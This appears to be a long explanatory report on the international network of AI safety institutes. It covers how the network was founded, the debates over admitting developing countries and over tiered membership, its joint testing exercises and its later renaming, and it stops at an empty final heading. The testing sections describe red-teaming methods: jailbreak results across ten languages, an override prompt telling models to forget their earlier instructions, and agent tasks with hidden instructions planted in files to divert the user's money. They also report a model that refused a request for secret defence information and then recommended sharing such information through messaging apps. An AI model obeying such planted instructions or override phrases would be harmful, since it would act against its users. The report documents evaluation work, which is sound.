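# Should the international network of AI safety institutes admit more developing countries and widen its work?

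## How the network was formed and who its first members were (2023 to November 2024)

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of ten public bodies, nine national and one belonging to the European Union, that test advanced artificial intelligence systems and compare their methods. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a rich economy.

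Two disputes have continued since the network's launch. The first is over whether to admit more countries of the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The second is over whether the network should study only what the most capable models can do, or also the harms that appear once hospitals, banks and government offices use AI.

### What an AI safety institute does

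An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain launched the first one in November 2023, at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to do research and pass information between governments, companies and academics, but its main job was to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack.

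Ministers expected the early evaluations to cover four subjects: abilities that would help criminals or weapon-makers, the strength of a system's safeguards, signs that a system could escape human control, and "societal impacts". The last subject included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and ministers expected to do part of this testing after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems. The first institute's plan therefore covered both model risk, which comes from what a model can do, and deployment risk, which comes from where someone uses it (for example, a mistranslated medical instruction or a refusal of credit that the applicant cannot appeal).

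The institute was not a regulator and had no power to stop the development or release of AI systems. It would not declare any system safe, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

The American institute dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Its tasks were to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers environments in which to test, with particular attention to the most advanced models. From the start, the department also said it would work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations".

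Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, fits this description only in part because it also enforces the EU's AI law. The paper also recorded an early form of the dispute over remit. Before the network existed, analysts were already complaining that the first institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias.

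### Why governments wanted to link them

British ministers said in 2023 that countries needed to cooperate on AI risks because the risks are global. At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024, and Britain made further arrangements with Canada and France.

Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a fuller case for a network in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). They began with the lack of shared terms. Governments had no agreed definition even of a frontier model (roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), let alone of the steps in testing one. A company might therefore have to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Allen and Adamson also pointed to economies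 of scale. Most of the institutes had budgets of around $10 million a year (Britain's was an outlier at about £50 million), and even the better established ones employed only 20 to 30 people, so they had good reason not to repeat each other's work.

Their remaining argument was about American influence. The EU was about to write detailed rules for frontier models, almost all of which came from American companies, and a shared forum would give the US government direct contact with the officials writing them. For that purpose, including the EU mattered much more than having many members.

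### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network's founding text came out of the second summit in the Bletchley series, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), dated 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not say who the key partners were or how a country might become one. Their list of possible joint work ran from exchanging evaluations and information about models to "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", which goes well beyond laboratory tests of frontier models. But they said only that the work "may include" these activities, and they set no goals or deadlines.

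The Independent noted that China was not among the signatories. As the summit opened, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced plans for a global network of institutes and for a meeting in the San Francisco area.

The U.S. Department of Commerce published the first official list of members on 18 September 2024, in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Compared with the list of Seoul signatories from May, it adds Kenya and omits Germany and Italy. The table compares the two lists and shows the state of each government's testing body, as CSIS and Araujo and colleagues described it that autumn.

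| Jurisdiction | Signed at Seoul | Founding member | Testing body in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | No institute announced |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Institute promised, with C$50 million |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | EU AI Office, also a regulator |
| France | Yes | Yes | New evaluation programme at two research institutions |
| Germany | Yes | No | Takes part only through the EU |
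| Italy | Yes | No | Takes part only through the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | AI Safety Institute |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No institute announced |
| Republic of Korea | Yes | Yes | Institute in preparation |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Digital Trust Centre, a university centre with a new role |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | AI Safety Institute |
| United States | Yes | Yes | AI Safety Institute, inside NIST |

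As the last column shows, the network did not require its members to have an AI safety institute, despite its name. The September announcement also allowed for an "equivalent government-backed scientific office". Australia and Kenya barely fit even that description, since they had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. Two founding members had therefore joined without first building a testing body, which counts against the argument that a developing country must build one before it can join.

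### How Kenya came in

In the September announcement, Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, did not explain why they had added Kenya. Neither that announcement nor the Seoul Statement set a number of places, but CSIS wrote that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage, as if it had taken a place meant for Germany or Italy. The EU's seat already covered both countries, while no existing seat covered any African country.

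Relations between Kenya and the United States did warm quickly in the months before. In April 2024 Raimondo visited Kenya and announced a partnership on AI, data and digital skills, which she described as the first of its kind with an African nation, according to VOA, the American public broadcaster. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Facilitating Data Flows and Empowering Digital Upskilling* mentions "potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". On 23 May, two days after the Seoul Statement, the two countries' presidents met in Washington. *Joint Statement by President Biden and President William Ruto of Kenya* (Biden and Ruto, 2024) promised a Strategic Dialogue on AI and included Biden's plan to make Kenya the first major non-NATO ally in sub-Saharan Africa.

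Kenya also had a diplomat who knew the subject. Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, had sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI since October 2023. According to InterMedia, a journal of media and regulatory policy, he was one of six Africans among the body's 39 members.

This circumstantial evidence suggests that Kenya got its seat through its relationship with the United States, which was organising the first meeting. It does not rule out that other members pressed for an African participant, and it does not show that Kenya met a published standard that its neighbours had failed to meet.

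### The launch and the mission statement

The members met on 20 and 21 November 2024. Developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network joined them for parts of the programme. The United States took the chair. Thigo led the Kenyan delegation. In KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, he described the network, much as the American hosts did, as a way to share knowledge and to "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation".

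NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists three agenda topics: synthetic content, meaning material that AI generates; the testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run; and risk assessments for advanced systems. Synthetic content does not fit neatly under frontier risk. The harms that concerned members included child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, and fraud by impersonation, which people were already suffering and which do not require the newest models. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The American contribution, $3.8 million from the US foreign aid agency, was the only pledge meant specifically for work in developing countries.

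The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work, including research, testing and guidance. Members would study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems and share the most relevant findings. They would also build common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises in which several members run the same evaluations and compare their results. The guidance work would cover shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results.

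The fourth area, inclusion, concerns countries outside the network. Members said they planned to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development" and to share their knowledge and technical tools "where appropriate", hoping to help more people take part in the science of AI safety. This offers outside governments help and contact, but no route to membership, no budget and no say in what the members test. Members also did not commit to studying the risks that outsiders consider most pressing, although they recognised the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity in the statement.

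### What the network is not

The network was founded on a statement of intent and a mission statement whose main verbs are "plan", "intend" and "hope", not on a treaty. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot block a release or order a company to hand over a model. The EU AI Office has legal powers, but they apply only within the EU.

The members have also published no admission procedure. At the launch they still had to discuss the details of governance and structure. A few weeks earlier, CSIS had observed that, because it had no rule, the group worked by consensus or by letting each member opt in. Araujo and colleagues had warned that, because AI safety institutes were such a new kind of organisation, the network might struggle to agree on membership criteria, and excluded countries might feel unfairly treated.

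The network's ten members have not changed. Kenya is on the official list of September 2024 and on the mission statement of that November, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute's report on a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, lists the same ten. These lists contradict some secondary accounts, which say that the network has more than 25 members or that Kenya joined after the launch.

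### Who belongs, and what the work covers

The network can change its membership without changing its remit, and vice versa, though people often argue as if admitting more developing countries would naturally widen the range of harms it examines. It could admit twenty more governments and go on testing frontier models only for help with cyberattacks. Or the present ten members could spend next year checking how medical chatbots perform in Swahili and Bengali without admitting anyone. Britain's 2023 plan included discrimination and privacy in the work of a purely national institute, before the network existed.

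CSIS also treated scope and membership as separate questions. Of the nine questions that Allen and Adamson put to the members, the first was which areas of work to take up and the last was whether to remain a closed group. They did connect the two, suggesting that developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed. That is a plausible prediction, but a new member with no vote on the programme might change very little. Much would depend on the terms of entry, which is why some later proposals focus on tiered membership, with different votes, duties and access for each class of member.

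The two demands also need different evidence. A government that asks for a seat has to show what it would contribute, or why decisions that affect its people should not be made without it. Someone who wants the network to test a credit-scoring system in Nairobi has to show that the harm is real and that an international group of AI testers is the right body to measure it. The second point is not obvious. Araujo and colleagues thought AI's effects on particular sectors were better left to the agencies already responsible for those sectors. A bank regulator, for example, can examine a refused loan without having a seat in the network.

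## The first proposals for wider membership, and the case for a small group (2024 to early 2025)

The network had no admission rule when it launched, and several think tanks proposed one in the months around the San Francisco meeting. The most detailed proposal came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) thought the network was still more a gathering of separate bodies than an organisation. They wanted it to have classes of membership, a small secretariat and some funding of its own.

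### Core, associate and observer members

Tiered membership is common in international bodies. Adan and colleagues cited the World Trade Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Their version for the network had these tiers:

| Tier | Who could enter | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Full vote, leadership of working groups, all shared material | Take part in all activities, lead working groups, help run the network (for example by hosting meetings) |
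| Associate | Countries with some focus on AI safety whose government work on it is still new | Places in working groups, some shared material, a seat at some decisions but no vote | Contribute to working groups, supply information for the shared material |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Places in particular working groups or projects, selected material | Give expert advice, join project groups, support public engagement |

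Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, because they would see everything the network shared. A country with a serious testing programme could still end up as an associate if the core members distrusted its security or its government. In the observer tier, a government with no AI safety programme would have the same standing as an AI company.

Most of the joint work would happen in working groups. Some would be permanent, such as one that monitors AI harms and incidents. Others would last only for a single project, such as building one evaluation. Adan and colleagues thought these temporary groups suited newcomers best, because if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project.

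The British and American institutes were already doing most of the secretarial work, with help from other US agencies. Under the proposal, the countries with the most developed institutes (probably the same two) would hold permanent positions in a secretariat, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation. Associates and observers could submit views but not hold a position.

Adan and colleagues proposed a joint fund to pay for the secretariat and the working groups, and to help members that could not afford to take part. They suggested that contributions could start as voluntary and later follow a formula based on, for example, national income, but they gave no figure. They did not propose using the fund to help countries build the institute they would need in order to vote, so a poor country could have its working-group costs paid for years and remain an associate.

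### The case for more members

Adan and colleagues argued that every country has some interest in AI safety testing, because an autonomous cyberattack or a biological weapon made with AI's help could reach any country. But they thought that an institute in every country might waste resources, and suggested that regional bodies could represent many governments at once.

They also expected that admitting countries close to the frontier of AI development, such as China and the United Arab Emirates, would make safety standards more consistent and reduce conflict between national rules. This is a good reason to admit countries with strong AI industries, but it gives little reason to admit those that mostly buy their AI from abroad.

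Two other arguments apply more directly to the Global South. One is the prediction that newcomers would notice overlooked hazards. The other concerns legitimacy, meaning that those affected by a body's work accept its authority. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, examined legitimacy most closely by comparing three groups that might write safety standards for frontier models: the signatories of the Seoul Statement working through their institutes, the United States and China (with or without the other signatories), and the existing AI committee of ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies.

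Fort rated the Seoul group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gave the ISO/IEC committee the opposite ratings. The committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers, among them Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, but its standards normally come up for revision only every five years, which is slow for AI. Fort was milder in the text, writing that the Seoul group's exclusivity "might slightly decrease its legitimacy" because it would be mainly a project of rich countries. China and others might then resist its standards. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. The group Fort rated did not yet include Kenya, though one African member among ten would hardly change Fort's description of it.

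Fort did not recommend enlarging the Seoul group. Its institutes could draft standards quickly and then submit them to the ISO/IEC committee, where many more countries have a vote. Countries outside the network would then have a say over the finished standard, but only after the institutes had chosen its subject and written the first draft.

### The case for a small group

The main worry about expansion is that newcomers would know less. CSIS warned that even countries with similar values might lack the expertise to contribute, which would make working together harder and could make it less productive. Adan and colleagues shared this concern and added that some new members might have weaker cybersecurity. They also expected existing members to be reluctant to work with rivals, and thought a larger group might agree only to what its least willing members would accept.

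The objection about expertise is reasonable, but it also applies to some rich members. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the British institute had recruited well-known AI researchers by the time it published its first progress report, 81 days after it was set up. The EU AI Office had an initial budget of €46.5 million, yet more than 100 days after its launch it had hired neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. National income is a poor guide to expertise, so a test would have to assess each institution.

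How much weight the security objection deserves depends on what the members actually send each other.

### Which test information institutes can share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the information held by the British and American institutes by the benefit of sharing it and the damage a leak could do. A leak might expose a company's secrets, or it might help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

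Thurnherr would share some material with the whole network by default. It includes lessons on setting up and staffing an institute, definitions of an AI incident, standards for managing risk and for deciding which models to test, and testing software such as Inspect, the British institute's platform. A government starting an institute from nothing needs these things, so the material most useful to a new member from the Global South is also the safest to share.

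Other material has to be judged case by case. Thurnherr's examples are unfinished research, forecasts of future models' abilities, and evaluation results released after a model's launch. Detailed test methods also belong here. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw out that ability, and a criminal who obtained their technique could do the same.

Thurnherr would keep the most sensitive information out of the network for now, though Britain or the United States might still share it with a trusted ally. This information covers pre-release access to models, pre-release test results, detailed reports of security breaches at AI companies, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

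Companies also have reason to resist wider sharing, because every additional recipient makes it more likely that a competitor will learn something valuable. They share voluntarily, so a company that thought an institute careless could stop cooperating. Adan and colleagues suspected that companies cooperate with the British and American governments partly because they operate in those countries and feel pressure from the governments. The network cannot apply such pressure, which is one reason the researchers advised against giving it access to unreleased models.

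Thurnherr's limits on sharing information weaken the security case against new members. They were designed for the existing network of ten, so even Canada and Kenya, which were already members, would not have received the most sensitive files. Expanding to thirty members would add risk mainly for information shared case by case, which members could refuse to share. Thurnherr called the scheme provisional, and it would need revising if, for example, institutes gained the power to compel companies to hand over information.

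### How far tiers answer the objections

Tiers deal fairly well with the worries about expertise and speed. An associate could work on a project that suits its knowledge without having to lead it, and it could not block the core members' decisions. Adan and colleagues recognised that the observer tier might still become unwieldy, so core members would have to limit it.

Adan and colleagues proposed giving both full voting rights and full access only to core members. Weak cybersecurity is a good reason to withhold a test method from a government, but not a reason to deny it a vote on what the network should test next. A government does not need to see a model's weights to vote for a joint exercise on Swahili or Hindi. The network could let every member vote on its programme and restrict sensitive files to those able to protect them.

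This arrangement harms legitimacy most. An associate could report an overlooked hazard, but the core members would decide whether to study it. They might well decline, because Adan and colleagues wanted the network to focus on evaluations, standards and information sharing, and leave other subjects, even important ones, to other forums.

### Kenya and India under the rule

Kenya joined without a testing body, so its case shows how the entry criteria would work in practice. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) said that the country had no laws specific to AI, that its AI research was disjointed and underfunded, and that only a quarter of university graduates completed a course in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The Kenya Bureau of Standards had released a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024, but this did not amount to a programme for testing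 advanced models.

Kenya has built up its AI administration since then, though mostly to coordinate policy. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a cabinet committee created on 30 June 2026 and a draft policy that would add a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat and technical working groups. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that Kenya was working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety. Neither account mentions a Kenyan AI safety institute. This does not prove that Kenya has none, but both would probably have mentioned an active national testing institute.

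On this evidence, Kenya, the only African founder, would be an associate rather than a core member. It would lose the equal say it has while the network works by consensus. Kenya could join the core only if core members read "equivalent national body" loosely enough to include an envoy's office or a cabinet committee, and nearly every government would then qualify. Adan and colleagues did not propose giving founding members a guaranteed vote or time to build an institute. Australia would have faced the same problem in autumn 2024.

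India was outside the network but had a better claim under the criteria. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists it in a second wave of countries where institutes were emerging, including Brazil and Germany. Because India's institute was not yet established, its tier would depend on how far the institute had progressed and whether core members trusted its security. If they accepted India as a core member, it would join with a vote while Kenya, an existing member, lost its vote. If they did not, both countries would be associates and only rich economies would vote.

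### China as a test of the rule

Judged on technical capacity alone, China would do much better than Kenya. Adan and colleagues noted that the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution, had built a widely used evaluation platform, and that a Chinese ministry's think tank was running its own tests of AI models. In *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) named the Chinese AI Safety Network among bodies that may play a role similar to an AI safety institute's.

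Adan and colleagues nevertheless suggested associate membership for China, or observer places for selected Chinese institutions and scientists, because the United States in particular feared that China would misuse AI. Britain had done something similar at Bletchley Park, where it invited Chinese officials to only some meetings. The compromise might be sensible, but it would put Kenya and China in the same tier for different reasons, Kenya because it lacked an institute and China because the core members did not trust it. Members could not then present the tiers as a purely technical ranking. If they published a separate political test, applicants would at least know which obstacle they faced.

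### Other recommendations from 2024

CSIS wanted the network to be open in principle to any country with minimum expertise and capacity. Each member's influence would grow with the money, time and knowledge it contributed, which would probably put Britain and the United States in charge. For countries below the minimum, CSIS suggested partnerships through bodies such as the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. This is stricter than the tiered proposal, because these countries would have no place of their own in the network. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in uniform testing rules, funded the report.

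*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website that draws on a report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, gave more attention to who would run the network. It compared a secretariat that rotates among members, one fixed in a single country, and one inside an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. Rotation would share influence but lose continuity, and a single host might favour its own priorities. An international organisation could reach countries without institutes and collect contributions according to national income, but the article predicted that it would work slowly and pay less attention to frontier risks as it balanced the interests of more countries. The article listed this loss of focus as a drawback, though someone who wants the network to study deployment risk might count it as a benefit. It also urged the network to work with the African Union,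 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and an AI cooperation centre linked to China and the BRICS group of emerging economies.

*To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024), from the think tank New America, proposed separate dialogues instead of new members. These would bring together civil society groups, academics, policymakers and business leaders, including people from the Global South. They would be loosely modelled on the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met to discuss nuclear risks. Such meetings are easier to start than a new class of membership, and they could include people whose governments have no interest in AI safety. But the institutes would not have to act on what participants told them.

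## What the network tested, and how its name and focus changed (November 2024 to July 2026)

While think tanks debated who should join the network, its members completed three joint exercises testing models before the network changed its name. The second, which tested models in ten languages, is the best evidence on whether the network needs members from the countries where people speak those languages.

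### The pilot exercise

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes mainly wanted to learn how separate teams could run the same test and compare results. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore initially recorded a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared code and logs and found that they had set different length limits and extracted the model's final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

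The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little text available for training, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all their worked examples in English, and members concluded that help from native speakers might make the test fairer.

The pilot used public tests on a public model. The British and American institutes did their more sensitive work outside the pilot. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported that the two had jointly tested a model from Anthropic.

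### Ten languages, two models

Singapore led the second exercise, with Japan's help, and the members published a summary in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The results are labelled Model A and Model B, with no indication of which is which.

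The English test set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions or safety rules), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to test how the models handled innocent questions. Members translated the set into nine other languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

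A third AI model then marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and not help anyone do harm. Human reviewers marked the same answers, and their verdict counted where it differed from the AI's.

On average, reviewers found 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. In the headline results, every language scored above 80% for Model A and 60% for Model B, and within about 10 to 15% of English. The table gives one result for each translated language, but these come from different parts of the test, so they can't be used to rank the languages.

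| Language | Reviewed by | Judge disagreed with people | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | One model answered half the prompts entirely in English |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | In 21 of 496 cases the Farsi answer was unacceptable and the English one acceptable |
| French | France | 8.3% | Success in resisting jailbreaks ranged from over 90% to 20%, depending on the technique |
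| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | Jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | The two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, and 29 only in English |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Telling a model to forget its earlier instructions often worked |
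| Mandarin Chinese | Australia | 10.6% | The models handled 65% and 67% of jailbreaks acceptably |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |

The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and the gap was largest for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. But on privacy, Model B scored about 14% lower in English than in its best other language.

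The models did about as badly on jailbreaks in Japanese and Korean, the languages of rich countries with large technology industries, as they did in Kiswahili. The current members therefore have their own reasons to test in many languages, whether or not they admit countries from the Global South.

The judge model repeatedly accepted harmful answers because they opened with a warning. Kenya's reviewers found other errors. In one, the judge recorded that a model had not refused, though its Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Native speakers were needed to catch such errors, which makes this testing slower and more expensive than running an automated grader.

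### How far to trust the language results

The percentages are rough because members based them on a single run per language and had only one reviewer each for Farsi and Telugu. Japan's team pointed out that reviewers could see which model had produced an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them. For Cantonese and Farsi, Canada translated only part of the test set and left out the jailbreaks, the category with the worst results in other languages.

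Reviewers also marked many Telugu answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Canada's team thought a model it had not properly tested in Telugu should usually have said it did not understand the language. A high score could therefore mean either that a model had good safeguards or that it understood the question too poorly to help a criminal.

Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems people use now. The exercise does show that developers cannot assume safeguards tested in English will work equally well in other languages.

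### Telugu without India, Farsi without Iran

Kenya, a member, reviewed the Kiswahili answers. Although India and Iran are not members, the network also tested Telugu and Farsi because Canada had native speakers who could do the work. The Farsi reviewer caught a problem that depended on local habits and that the judge model missed. When asked for secret defence information, a model refused, but then recommended sharing such information through messaging apps popular among Farsi speakers, such as Telegram.

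Singapore has also worked with countries outside the network. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, describes a test of cultural bias that Singapore carried out with partner institutes in nine Asia-Pacific countries. More than 350 people took part, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

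So the network can test a country's languages without admitting it, but speakers living abroad cannot always replace people who know the local law and institutions. The Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law, as it would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright abuse, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. The team advised the network to decide on the legal and cultural setting before the next exercise.

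That problem would matter more in a test of a hospital's chatbot or a bank's loan system, where the correct answer depends on national rules. Even then, the network could hire local experts or work with a local university. Language coverage is therefore a better argument for partnerships than for full membership. A government has a stronger case for membership if it also wants a say in what the network tests.

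Kenya's work shows that a country did not need a large, established institute to do useful work. Vij and colleagues credited the Kiswahili chapter to "Kenya AISI", but they used such labels for all kinds of government offices, so the credit does not establish that Kenya had a permanent testing institute. Under the tiered membership that Adan and colleagues proposed, Kenya could have done all of its work as an associate, without a vote.

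### AI agents, and Kenya's own test tasks

The third exercise covered AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. The European Commission says the network published the results to accompany its meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The United States had helped run the pilot but did not take part in this exercise.

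The fraud and leaks part tested agents in nine languages, including Hindi, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed a task by refusing the harmful request or avoiding the trap. On average, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B 23% (these are not the Models A and B from the language exercise). Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but the pattern varied with the model and the type of risk.

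These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks. The two judge models also disagreed with people more often than the judge in the language exercise had, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

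Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools that agents needed to attempt them. This gave an African member some influence over which harms the network tested, in addition to its translation work. The set was small, and an outside partner could also have written it, but people in Kenya and elsewhere already suffer from fraud. Fraud also fits the network's interest in advanced AI, since agents might make it easier to commit.

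In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU and Australia ran hacking tasks on two other models, and members including Kenya studied the records. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The members again learned more about how to run a test than about how dangerous the models were.

### Three new names

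Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

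The government also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to eWeek, a technology news site. This was a change from 2023, when ministers expected the institute's tests to cover biased outputs and discrimination. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the institute had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thought that the government was moving from safety towards national security.

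The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST also says that the center takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims could affect membership as well as testing, since a government that holds them may be reluctant to admit a rival such as China.

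The network changed its name in December 2025, after the American center hosted a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for measurement science to keep pace with AI. Britain also became the network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the network's renaming as one of a series that removed the word "safety".

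Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. They may have pressed the other members to follow, though their official accounts do not mention any such pressure. Canada, Singapore and Australia still had AI safety institutes in July 2026, and Australia had set up its institute after joining the network.

### What the members agreed in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement about testing that the network published in February 2026. Most are rules of good scientific practice. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, check their results for faults and describe how uncertain those results are. The last point is that testers should consider how well models perform in different languages and cultures,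 because safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system. The network suggested that testing in several languages may be necessary, but did not specify which languages or who should pay.

Members also listed unresolved questions. They all thought testers should examine complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not agreed how. The difference matters for deployment risk because a tester can measure a model's medical knowledge in a laboratory, but a clinic's chatbot also depends on the instructions, documents and safety filters its developer has added.

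Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses the problem and argues that people experience the benefits and risks of AI mainly through such systems. According to AISI's summary, its advice includes building realistic test environments and choosing data that represent the people who will use the system. France and Canada published papers on other open questions.

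The network, still with its original ten members, issued its first formal guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI for governments and businesses. It explains how to choose an existing test, set it up, run it and find errors. It tells evaluators to compare an automated judge's marks with human judgements on a representative sample, the step that had exposed many mistakes in the language exercise. It also tells them to match the test to real use as closely as is practical, for example by imitating how customers talk to a company's chatbot.

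The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly those that measure what a model can do. It leaves out safeguard testing and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which were the subjects of the network's last two exercises. It also doesn't cover how to design new tests or interpret results, although the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had planned common guidance on interpretation in 2024. The members may return to some of these subjects, and they have said they will give agents particular attention next.

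### Did the remit narrow?

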